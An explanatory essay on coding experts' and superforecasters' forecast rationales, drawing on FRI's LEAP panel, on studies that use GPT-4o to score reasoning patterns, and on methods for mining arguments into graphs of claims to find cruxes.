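The best recent material for such a comparison comes from LEAP, the standing panel that Mayland's forecasts come from. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI set up the panel and reports its first three waves. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly wave has five or six questions, which participants answer alone. FRI dropped the XPT's team debates because they had mostly failed to resolve disagreements.

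The three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales, but the public wrote most of them. Experts and superforecasters together wrote a little over 600,000. The average expert rationale was 92 words long, and only a quarter were longer than 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters' rationales. This difference in length could distort a comparison of high and low forecasters. On the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030, the superforecasters' median was 8% and the experts' was 20%. If researchers pooled the two groups, many of the low forecasters would be superforecasters, and the low group would seem to mention more reasons of every kind simply because its members write more.

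FRI pays experts up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. People and language models judge the rationales together, using criteria that FRI keeps secret so that participants can't game them. In the first wave, participants could win $200 for their thoughts on the limitations of AI. FRI told them that a good way to win was to name an important limitation that few others would mention but many would accept on reflection. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it makes counts of how often each limitation appears less informative, because participants had a financial reason to skip the ones everyone shares.

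The survey also gives forecasters reasons to cite. For a question about drugs discovered with AI, FRI told participants that such drugs had done unusually well in the first phase of clinical trials and about as well as other drugs in the second, and that getting from the first phase to approval takes about ten years. In their rationales, high forecasters stressed the first-phase results, while low forecasters stressed the second-phase results and the time to approval. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background makes the forecasts less independent.

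### How much of the variation is disagreement

On many questions, LEAP participants give a range as well as a central estimate, by naming the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI fits a probability curve to each person's three numbers and combines the curves. It can then divide the total variance in two:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of the forecasters' means

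For example, suppose two forecasters expect 20% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each forecaster's variance is 100, and the variance of their means is also 100, so half of the total variance comes from uncertainty within each forecaster and half from disagreement between them.

The experts' real answers give almost the same result. Across all the questions that asked for ranges, 51% of the variation was between experts and 49% was within individual experts. Among the public, 63% was between people. These shares depend on the shape of the fitted curves, particularly in the tails, where FRI has to extrapolate. They exclude questions that asked for a single probability, including the one about the Millennium Prize.

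So about half of the variation is disagreement that comparing high and low rationales might help explain. Profession explains little of it. When FRI compared the four kinds of expert, 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work for AI companies.

Rationales may not show what forecasters disagree about, and the variance split doesn't show it either. For example, suppose two economists are forecasting growth in 2030. One thinks rapid AI progress is 50% likely and expects growth of 7% with it and 2% without it, so forecasts 4.5% on average. The other thinks it is 10% likely and expects 6% with it and 2% without it, so forecasts 2.4%. Their rationales might discuss only investment and productivity. But if the second economist accepted the first one's 50%, their forecast would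 rise to 4%, closing 1.6 points of the 2.1-point gap. Most of the gap therefore comes from how likely they think rapid AI progress is. Researchers can find this out by asking for growth forecasts under different AI scenarios, but might miss it if they only code the text.

### FRI's rationale analyses

For each question, FRI publishes a "rationale analysis", a list of themes with a few sentences on what high and low forecasters wrote about each, and some quotations. The analyses are clear and often illuminating, but they don't include a codebook, counts, figures for agreement between coders, or the cutoff between high and low forecasters. Readers learn that "many" or "a few" forecasters gave a reason, but can't tell whether "many" means 30% or 70%, or whether a second analyst would have come up with the same themes. FRI is looking for ways to publish some of the rationales without compromising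 privacy, which would let other people code them.

FRI came closer to formal coding with its question about AI's limitations. Participants in the first wave answered in their own words, and FRI grouped the answers into seven categories, including hallucination, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked everyone to forecast what share of the panel would consider each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030. Asking about every category avoids a weakness of counting mentions, since a person who doesn't mention a reason may still believe it.

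In the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, a reader encouraged FRI to focus more on underlying cruxes and less on numerical estimates. A member of the LEAP team replied that the two are closely related, since questions that work as cruxes have a high value of information. FRI plans to sort participants into "schools of thought" with similar forecasts across many questions, then look for near-term questions on which the schools differ sharply, which Murphy and colleagues also call cruxes. But to confirm that such a question is a crux, someone would still have to ask whether its answer would change the schools' other forecasts.

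### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts, run between 18 August and 15 September 2025, that asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. For comparison, the last row of this table gives a simple calculation of the chance of at least one solution if solutions keep arriving at random at the historical rate of one in the 25 years after the prize began.

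| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of experts | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Upper quartile of experts | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Historical rate | 9% | 19% | 46% |

For 2027 and 2030, the median expert's forecasts almost exactly match those implied by the historical rate. Probably few experts made this calculation, and it covers solutions with or without AI. Still, it shows that base rates alone don't justify a forecast of 10% for 2030. Low forecasters also needed other arguments, such as doubts about AI or the slowness of the prize committee.

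FRI's rationale analysis finds these differences, among others:

| Subject | High forecasters | Low forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's remark that it was close to solving a problem | Strong evidence | Mostly no mention, or dismissed as corporate talk |
| Maths Olympiad medals and benchmark scores | Signs of rapid progress that will continue | A different kind of challenge |
| Current AI designs | Good enough with modest improvements, proof-checking tools and human help | Incapable of the necessary creativity |
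| Past record | Mostly no mention, or no longer relevant | One problem solved in 25 years |
| "Substantially assist" | Any meaningful speed-up counts | AI's part must be something people couldn't have done alone |

Two of the entries are "mostly no mention", but they don't mean the same thing. FRI told every participant in its background notes that only one of the seven problems had been solved, so high forecasters who left this out had seen it and presumably thought it unimportant. The notes didn't include the DeepMind remark. Some low forecasters may have ignored it, and others may never have heard of it, in which case a sentence about it from FRI could have changed their forecasts.

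### Which reasons held up

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

The remark from DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did well as a prediction. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and the solution came about two months after the year and a half he had allowed. But it came from a rival company, OpenAI, whose agents needed less than four days, while DeepMind had a team of 20 people who had already spent three years on the problem. Any attempt to grade reasons after the fact has to choose how to define them. This one failed if the codebook defines it as "DeepMind is about to solve it", but held up if the definition is "people working on these problems think AI can solve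 one soon".

The high forecasters' other main argument, that progress on easier mathematics would carry over to harder mathematics, held up even better. The low forecasters were right that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and a Millennium problem can take a career, but they overestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other. One mathematician had written that the current generation of AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics. Another low forecaster doubted that any company had a financial reason to try. One respondent put the chance that any of the problems could be solved at no more than 60%.

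The low forecasters read the question more accurately, because FRI's rules are close to the narrow reading. The rules require most of a panel of five mathematicians to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably would have been impossible without AI. The difference between the readings hardly mattered in the end, because AI did so much of the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. That dispute could affect who gets the credit, and perhaps what the panel would call original.

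Low forecasters will probably also do well on the 2027 question, and many of them will do so for a good reason. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait means OpenAI's solution can't win a prize before September 2028. The one earlier prize took more than seven years, and a similar delay would also push this one past 2030. The outcome is still somewhat uncertain because FRI's wording requires credible reports from the institute that a solution exists, but doesn't explicitly require a prize.

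If the answer for 2027 is "no", a forecaster who gave 2% because of the waiting period will get the same score as one who gave 2% because AI could never do such mathematics. The most optimistic tenth of experts, who gave at least 44.5%, will score badly even if they foresaw the solution itself. Accuracy scores don't capture these differences in reasoning, but coders could record whether each low forecaster relied on the rules or on the limits of AI.

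### FrontierMath and coding benchmarks

No waiting period complicated the question about FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems. The best model had solved 19% of the problems when the survey began. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

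High forecasters pointed to the recent trend, the gains from letting models use more computing power on each problem, and how easily computers can check mathematical answers. Many low forecasters thought the fastest progress was already over, or that there wasn't enough good mathematical data to train on. The high forecasters were clearly closer to the truth, but even their arguments often implied numbers that were too low. One wrote that scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months, a pace that would have brought models to only about 60% by September 2026. The same expert also predicted that the gains would grow as scores approached 50%, which turned out to be the important part of the forecast. Another expert thought 70–80% was plausible by 2028.

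Experts were also too cautious about programming. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no earlier model had solved.

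These three results support the high forecasters' reasons, but they all depend on how fast AI improved at tasks with checkable answers, so they are not independent tests. An expert could have been right about all three by judging that one subject well, or just by being optimistic about everything. To tell the difference, researchers would need to code the same people's rationales on other subjects, such as drug approvals and driverless cars, where high forecasters relied on different arguments.

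### When the number hides the reason

Sorting rationales into high and low can group forecasters who expect a lot from AI with those who expect little, because people with similar numbers don't always have similar views. LEAP asked what share of scientific papers in three fields would mention AI in their abstracts by 2030. It found that a significant proportion of forecasters gave low numbers because they expected AI to become so common that scientists would no longer bother to mention it, just as they don't mention using a computer. Others gave low numbers because they thought AI was too unreliable, or older researchers too set in their ways.

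The Forecasting Research Institute describes a similar case in its fourth wave. Some forecasters attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies greatly increase their revenue without hiring more staff. The two views have almost opposite implications for the following decade, although forecasters who held them could agree on where the figures were heading.

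Summaries of forecasts can leave out what forecasters thought their answers meant. On 23 February 2026, FRI published the results of its fifth wave, in which it asked when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of those who gave early dates thought the result would mean little. They pointed out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and that many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial data, which suit computers. ForecastBench also tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one respondent wrote that "given enough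 evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

The complaint is partly fair. FRI's post did mention that people debate the significance of the milestone, and the full report gave the objections, but readers of the post would not have learned that superforecasters were among those raising them. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest, because it sells superforecasters' forecasts and its customers might reasonably wonder whether they still need them. Its evidence is a handful of quotations, and it gives no more counts than FRI's own analyses do. One of the superforecasters it quotes thought the last bit of improvement would be brutally hard for AI. Coding the rationales could settle the argument with little effort. "Bullish" is the wrong word if doubts about the test are much more common among superforecasters who gave early dates than among those who gave late ones.

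Numerical summaries can mislead in the same way. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events in December 2030. Someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

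### Language models as coders

Reading the 600,000 words from LEAP's experts and superforecasters once would take about 40 hours, and coding them would take much longer. A language model can apply a codebook to all of them in minutes. But its mistakes don't simply cancel out, even if it makes them at the same rate for every group.

Two numbers describe a coder's errors. Sensitivity is the share of texts containing a reason that the coder marks correctly, and specificity is the share of texts without it that the coder correctly leaves unmarked. The rate at which the model reports a reason is then:

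reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a reason appears in 40% of high forecasters' rationales and 20% of low forecasters', and the model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The measured rates will be 38% in the high group (0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 60%) and 24% in the low group (0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%), so the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14. In general, errors of this kind multiply the difference by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which here is 0.7, so a crux that separates the groups will look weaker than it is.

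Errors that differ between the groups are more dangerous, because they can create a false difference. For example, low forecasters tend to state outright that current AI designs have fundamental limits, while a high forecaster may concede this in half a sentence before arguing for 70%. If 30% of each group make the point, and the model detects 80% of the cases among low forecasters but only 60% among high ones, then with the same specificity of 0.9 the measured rates will be 31% and 25%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the difference in writing style.

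Researchers can correct both problems by having people code a random sample of texts from each group and comparing the results with the model's. In the first example, people would find the reason about two percentage points more often than the model among high forecasters, and four points less often among low forecasters. Adding those corrections to the model's 38% and 24% gives the true 40% and 20%. The researchers need to sample each group separately, because a single correction for everyone would leave the six-point gap in the second example.

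Correction removes the bias, but it also limits how much work the model saves. Suppose the model codes 1,000 high forecasters' rationales, and both the model and people code another 200. The corrected estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 points using the 200 hand-coded texts alone. The model's coding of 1,000 texts reduces the error about as much as coding another 57 by hand. For the low group, where the reason is rarer and false alarms matter more, the gain is close to zero. The model has to be considerably more accurate than in this example to save much labour.

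Using several models and taking a vote may not help much, because the models can make the same mistakes. If most of them misread a sarcastic remark about DeepMind, they will outvote a model that understood it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, argues that correlated errors undermine panels of language-model judges. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.44, averaging nine judges is only about as precise as averaging two independent ones.

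Correcting a model against hand-coded texts only makes it agree with the people who coded them, and they can be wrong too. If those people agree with each other no better than the two human rights lawyers did, the researchers need to improve the codebook before they correct the model.

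## Automated scoring of how forecasters reason

Most automated research on rationales measures how well people reason, whatever the subject, rather than recording which reasons they give, as a codebook does. Researchers score each text for habits such as citing a base rate or sounding certain, then check whether people with those habits forecast more accurately. Nearly all of this work uses geopolitical tournaments, because hundreds of their questions have known answers.

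### Word counts, topic models and classifiers

The simplest tools count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program popular with psychologists, measures what share of a text's words belong to categories such as tentativeness ("maybe", "perhaps") or the future ("will", "soon"). In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) used LIWC and measures of readability, emotion and uncertainty to compare the 500 most accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with the 500 least accurate. The accurate forecasters wrote more, and their prose was harder to read. They also expressed less emotion, hedged more and referred to the past more often. A classifier using only the text correctly identified a forecaster's group about 70% of the time.

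Zong and colleagues found the opposite result for hedging when they studied stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. This time they compared each analyst's better forecasts with the same analyst's worse ones, and the better ones contained fewer uncertain statements. Perhaps good forecasters hedge more than bad ones, but everyone is right more often when they feel sure. A habit that identifies good forecasters may therefore not show which of their forecasts are more accurate.

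Topic models identify groups of words that tend to occur together. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) applied one to explanations from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. More cooperative teams forecast better, as did teams that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities. To find habits common to every subject, the researchers kept only words that appeared in explanations for at least ten different questions. This filter suited their purpose, but it removes most of the words someone would use to state a crux.

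*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether good forecasters use comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that supply a base rate. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch was in 2017. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise answers like the second, which use a comparison class, from words such as "average" and "last".

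The preprint *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* reports a correlation of .32 between use of comparison classes and accuracy in the ACE data, and .18 in a 2019 tournament. (Zero means no relation, and one means a perfect one.) Forecasters' own reports were less useful. In ACE's final season, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class, and their answers correlated only .15 with accuracy and .29 with the classifier's scores.

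### Sixty reasoning patterns

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, replaced word lists with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote short definitions of sixty reasoning patterns and predicted whether each would go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither. For example, they expected higher accuracy with "Statistical Reasoning" (using past data or a base rate) and lower accuracy with "Simplification Bias" (oversimplifying a complex situation).

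They started with 424,764 ACE rationales and kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words. The minimum length removed stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. These filters left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words. GPT-4o was given each rationale along with the question, its rules, the date and the forecaster's probability, and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

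The measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To allow for some questions being harder than others, the researchers compared each forecast with the local crowd, the median of up to 11 forecasts that other people had just made:

advantage = (crowd median − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

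Suppose the crowd says 30% and a forecaster says 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's advantage is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If it does, the advantage is 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32. Even if 10% is the right probability, the forecaster will score much worse than the crowd one time in ten. No analysis of the text can predict this luck, which is why correlations for single forecasts are always low. To compare forecasters, the researchers averaged each one's standardised scores over at least ten questions, so much of the luck cancels out.

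The researchers then combined the patterns into one composite score with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. They first dropped the ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the other 50, LASSO kept 19 for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts and 20 for predicting the accuracy of forecasters. The researchers always tested the formula on questions or forecasters they had not used to fit it.

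The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with accuracy:

| Data | Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, all 55,463 rationales | Sixty patterns | .19 | .51 |
| | Older text tools | .06 | .39 |
| ACE, 5,190 rationales rated by people | Sixty patterns | .23 | .50 |
| | Human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| Questions resolved in 2025 | Sixty patterns | .16 | .46 |
| | Human ratings | .19 | .33 |

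A correlation of .19 means that the composite accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts. It accounts for about 26% of the variation between forecasters, where the correlation is .51. When Karvetski and colleagues used one season to predict the next, forecasters' past accuracy correlated .70 with their later accuracy, compared with .55 for the composite. The composite is therefore most useful for people who have no track record yet.

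It is also much better at detecting weak rationales than at ranking good ones. The researchers sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. The average advantage over the crowd rose by 0.09 across the lowest three groups, 0.01 across the middle three, and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern for forecasters was similar but less extreme.

GPT-4o might have scored ACE rationales well because its training data included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015. The 2025 data, from an FRI experiment, mostly address this concern. The experiment had 24 questions that resolved well after the model's training data ended, and the formula fitted to ACE worked almost as well on that data without refitting.

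GPT-4o received each forecaster's probability along with the text, and none of the six prompt variations withheld it, so some of the composite's predictive power may come from the probability. The older tools analyse only words. The people who rated the ACE rationales didn't see the probabilities either, so they couldn't judge whether a forecast matched its explanation. That match is the pattern with the largest positive coefficient in the composite. The composite's lead over human raters in the ACE data, .23 to .07, is therefore not a fair comparison of how well each evaluates the rationales. On single forecasts in the 2025 data, the human ratings did slightly better than the composite.

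Human readers overrate long rationales. In the ACE data, their ratings correlated .62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast. Anyone who looks for cruxes in the rationales that readers rate highest will therefore probably end up with the longest ones. Readers also barely penalised extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast.

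### Good reasoning on both sides of a crux

Karvetski and colleagues kept their patterns general so that the same sixty would work for a question about Greek debt or a North Korean missile. None of the patterns records a crux, which is a particular belief about a particular question. In the forecasts for driverless ride-hailing in 2027, for example, annual doubling gives 2.2% and annual tripling gives 7.3%. Two people who disagree about the growth rate could still cite the same sources, consider the time left and admit what they don't know, and they would then get nearly identical scores on all sixty patterns.

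Software can also use the content of a rationale without revealing which parts matter. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, trained a neural network to answer Good Judgment Open questions each day from the crowd's recent forecasts. It was right on 78.8% of days when given only the probabilities, and on 81.3% when also given the questions and written justifications. A simple weighted vote did better than the network in the last quarter of the time a question was open. The text evidently contains information that the probabilities don't, but the network outputs only a yes or a no.

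Pattern scores could help identify disagreements that arise because people reason differently about everything, as FRI suspected of its sceptics and concerned participants. If FRI is right, the two groups should differ on patterns such as "Statistical Reasoning" and "Abstract Reasoning", even on subjects other than AI. Scoring their rationales would be an easy way to check.

### Weighting reasons and flagging mismatches

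Quality scores can be combined with a codebook. Suppose 36 of 90 low forecasters, or 40%, say that AI progress is about to stop. The researchers remove the 30 rationales with the lowest composite scores, 24 of which make this claim. That leaves 12 of 60, or 20%, so the claim is much less common among people who explained themselves well. It might still be true, and it might still be a crux for those who believe it, but the researchers have a reason to examine other claims first. Removing the worst third makes better use of the composite than weighting each rationale individually, because the composite hardly distinguishes between the rest.

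A quality score can't show when several careful forecasters all rely on the same fact, such as the remark from DeepMind. *Tell Me Why* (2025) treats revealing such overlaps as the main value of rationales.

Weighting also gives people a reason to imitate good reasoning. In ACE, the organisers gave randomly chosen forecasters a short training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. Training raised scores on five patterns, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based", but the two groups were almost equally accurate. People can evidently learn to write more like good forecasters without forecasting any better, and panels that pay prizes for rationales already encourage them to try.

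Scoring can also find rationales that don't match their forecasts. A rationale counts as misaligned if the outcome it presents as most likely doesn't have the highest probability in the forecast, or if it sounds much more or less certain than the forecast. Suppose a rationale argues that AI will almost certainly solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, but the forecast is 2%. The forecaster might have made a typing error, or might be relying on the prize's waiting period without saying so. In either case, a coder who files the rationale's arguments under "reasons for a low forecast" will be wrong. The XPT teams' joint rationales would often be flagged by mistake, because they argue for both high and low numbers. A rationale that matches its forecast may also leave out the real reason for it.

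These flags depend on which patterns the model scores together. When GPT-4o scored all sixty at once, it found "Forecaster Error", a mistake in turning a rationale into a number, so rarely that the researchers dropped the pattern. When it scored that pattern alone, it gave the top score to 473 of 500 rationales, and for misalignment it did so for 497 of 500. The researchers think the model has to compare related patterns to tell them apart. Someone who wants only the mismatches should therefore still score the full set and check a sample by hand.

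### From geopolitics to AI

The composite's coefficients were fitted with LASSO to predict accuracy on geopolitical questions that were typically open for weeks or months. The status quo usually wins on such questions, and the formula favours people who mention how little time is left. It penalises forecasters for looking only at the case at hand without precedents ("Inside View"), abstract reasoning, causal reasoning and words like "could" and "might". It is hard to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2100 without these, because nothing like it has happened before. Weighting rationales with this formula would therefore probably favour the sceptics regardless of the evidence about AI.

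The XPT gives some idea of whether that would be justified. Four of its first 38 questions to resolve were about AI benchmarks and competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on those four, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters, who had earned their title on geopolitical questions, did worse on these AI questions than experts without that record.

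The experts' lead doesn't justify giving them extra weight either. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

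Individual accuracy showed no clear relation to beliefs about long-run risk, so the composite, which predicts accuracy imperfectly, is unlikely to show a clearer one. That test is weak, however, because the most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which would make a real relation hard to detect. The choice of weights matters a good deal. The simple average of the experts' and superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 12% and 2.13%, is about 7%. Doubling the experts' weight raises it to 8.7%, and doubling the superforecasters' weight lowers it to 5.4%.

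There is a better case for screening out weak rationales. Members of the public who answered the XPT's questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a far larger gap than any between experts and superforecasters. Removing the weakest of the public's many LEAP rationales before looking for cruxes seems reasonable if researchers check whether they are removing one side of the argument more than the other.

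As LEAP's questions resolve, researchers could fit a new formula to forecasts about AI itself. The forecasts would need to cover subjects other than benchmarks so that the formula doesn't simply reward optimism.

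## Argument mining: turning rationales into graphs of claims

Argument mining keeps the content of a forecaster's reasoning, which scores for reasoning patterns ignore. Software splits a text into claims and works out which ones support or attack others. The result is a graph, in which researchers can look for the claims that the forecast depends on. A link in this graph means that one claim is a reason to believe or doubt another, whereas a link in a causal diagram means that one event helps bring about another.

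### One rationale, stage by stage

Here is an invented rationale for a forecast of 40% that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030:

> AI could well help solve one of these by 2030. Models already win Olympiad medals, and DeepMind says it is close. But these problems need new ideas, and today's models don't have any. If the institute takes years to confirm a proof, even a solution in 2028 won't count.

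*ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks for language models, describes the traditional steps. Software finds the stretches of text that do some arguing, labels each one (as a premise or a conclusion, for instance), decides which pairs are related, and then decides what the relation is. The rationale might come out like this:

| | Claim | Role | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI could well help to solve a problem by 2030 | Conclusion | |
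| B | Models win Olympiad medals | Premise | Supports A |
| C | DeepMind says it is close | Premise | Supports A |
| D | The problems need new ideas | Premise | Attacks A, together with E |
| E | Today's models have no new ideas | Premise | Attacks A, together with D |
| F | If confirmation takes years, a 2028 solution won't count | Premise | Attacks A, if the condition holds |

Even a text this short is awkward to graph. D counts against A only if E is also true, but most argument graphs link claims only in pairs. So the software must either merge D and E into one claim or draw two attacks on A that each look sufficient alone.

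The next stage merges paraphrases by different authors. In key point analysis, which dates from 2020, software produces a short list of points and matches each author's claims to them, so researchers can count how many people made each point. "DeepMind says it is close" and "Hassabis expects a result within eighteen months" belong under the same point, but "DeepMind always says it is close" belongs under a different one, even though it shares more words with the first. A list of points doesn't show how they relate to each other. *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) argues that key point analysis should also recover these relationships, and proposes a benchmark for it.

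Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) describe a way to build the joint graph in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*. Their program merges two arguments if both support or both attack the same claim and they score at least 0.5 for similarity in meaning. The sarcastic remark about DeepMind would therefore stay separate, as long as the software had already recognised it as an attack. The researchers chose 0.5 because it gave the best results in early experiments, but this doesn't show that people would consider the merged arguments the same.

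Merged arguments also need a common strength. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of an argument have strengths of 0.2 and 0.7, and the merged version gets the average, 0.45. Averaging is reasonable for a group forecast, but it would ruin a search for cruxes, because the difference between 0.2 and 0.7 may be exactly what the two forecasters disagree about. A crux map should merge the wording but keep each forecaster's strength.

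### How accurate the stages are

When John Lawrence and Chris Reed surveyed the field in 2019, researchers typically trained classifiers for these stages on texts that people had annotated. Language models can now attempt every stage from a prompt. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) compares a full pipeline with one that starts from claims already marked by people. Results are substantially better with the marked claims, so the main bottleneck is still the first stage, finding where claims begin and end, rather than labelling or linking them.

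That test is strict, since a claim counts as found only if it matches the human version exactly. Someone looking for cruxes can tolerate a misplaced boundary but not a missing claim. ArgBench avoids most of the difficulty by assuming that each unit of argument is one sentence. In the invented rationale, this would combine B and C, although a forecaster might be impressed by the medals and dismiss DeepMind's remark.

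Researchers usually report macro-F1 for links. The F1 score for a category combines the share of true cases the software finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across categories. Suppose 90 links are supports and 10 are attacks. Software that labels every link "support" is right 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 because it scores zero on attacks. Missing the attacks matters for forecasts because a graph without them leaves out most of the low forecasters' case.

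*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tested several methods on annotated essays. Prompted language models had a higher macro-F1 than models trained specifically for the task, probably because the training data contained too few examples of one claim attacking another. The best prompted method had one model argue for a label, another argue against it, and a third decide, but only on selected pairs of claims. Debating every pair gave worse results than one of the simpler methods. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, calls it "still an open question" how closely language models can approximate human annotators when labeling relations between claims.

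Errors accumulate from stage to stage. Suppose software finds 85% of claims and correctly labels 80% of the links between the claims it finds. The software can recover a link only if it finds both claims, so only 58% of the true links reach the graph (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.8). For an argument with two links in a row, the chance that both reach the graph is 39%. Long arguments are therefore less likely than short ones to reach the graph intact, and forecasters who make simple points will seem to have the better-supported case.

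Forecast rationales are also harder to mine than essays. Kotamraju and Blanco found that the 96,664 justifications they collected from Good Judgment Open "rarely fall into these argumentation frameworks". The median justification was one sentence long, and about half contained a negation. LEAP's expert rationales are longer, but anyone mining them should still annotate a sample by hand first instead of relying on accuracy figures for essays.

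### From a graph to candidate cruxes

To find the claims that matter most, researchers give each claim a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. They then work inwards from the outermost claims to the conclusion. A common rule for this is DF-QuAD (Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues published in 2016. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, restate it. The first step combines all the supporters of a claim into one number and all its attackers into another:

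combined strength = 1 − (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − xₙ)

The second step moves the base score up or down:

- If support is greater: strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)
- If attack is greater: strength = base − base × (attack − support)

If they are equal, the base score stays the same.

For example, a conclusion with a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.4 has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7. Without the supporter its strength would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and without the attacker it would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Removing the supporter changes the strength by 0.4 and removing the attacker changes it by 0.2, so the supporter is the better candidate for a crux. A claim that affects the conclusion only indirectly can matter as much as one attached to it. If a new claim of strength 0.5 attacks the supporter, the supporter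 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the conclusion falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

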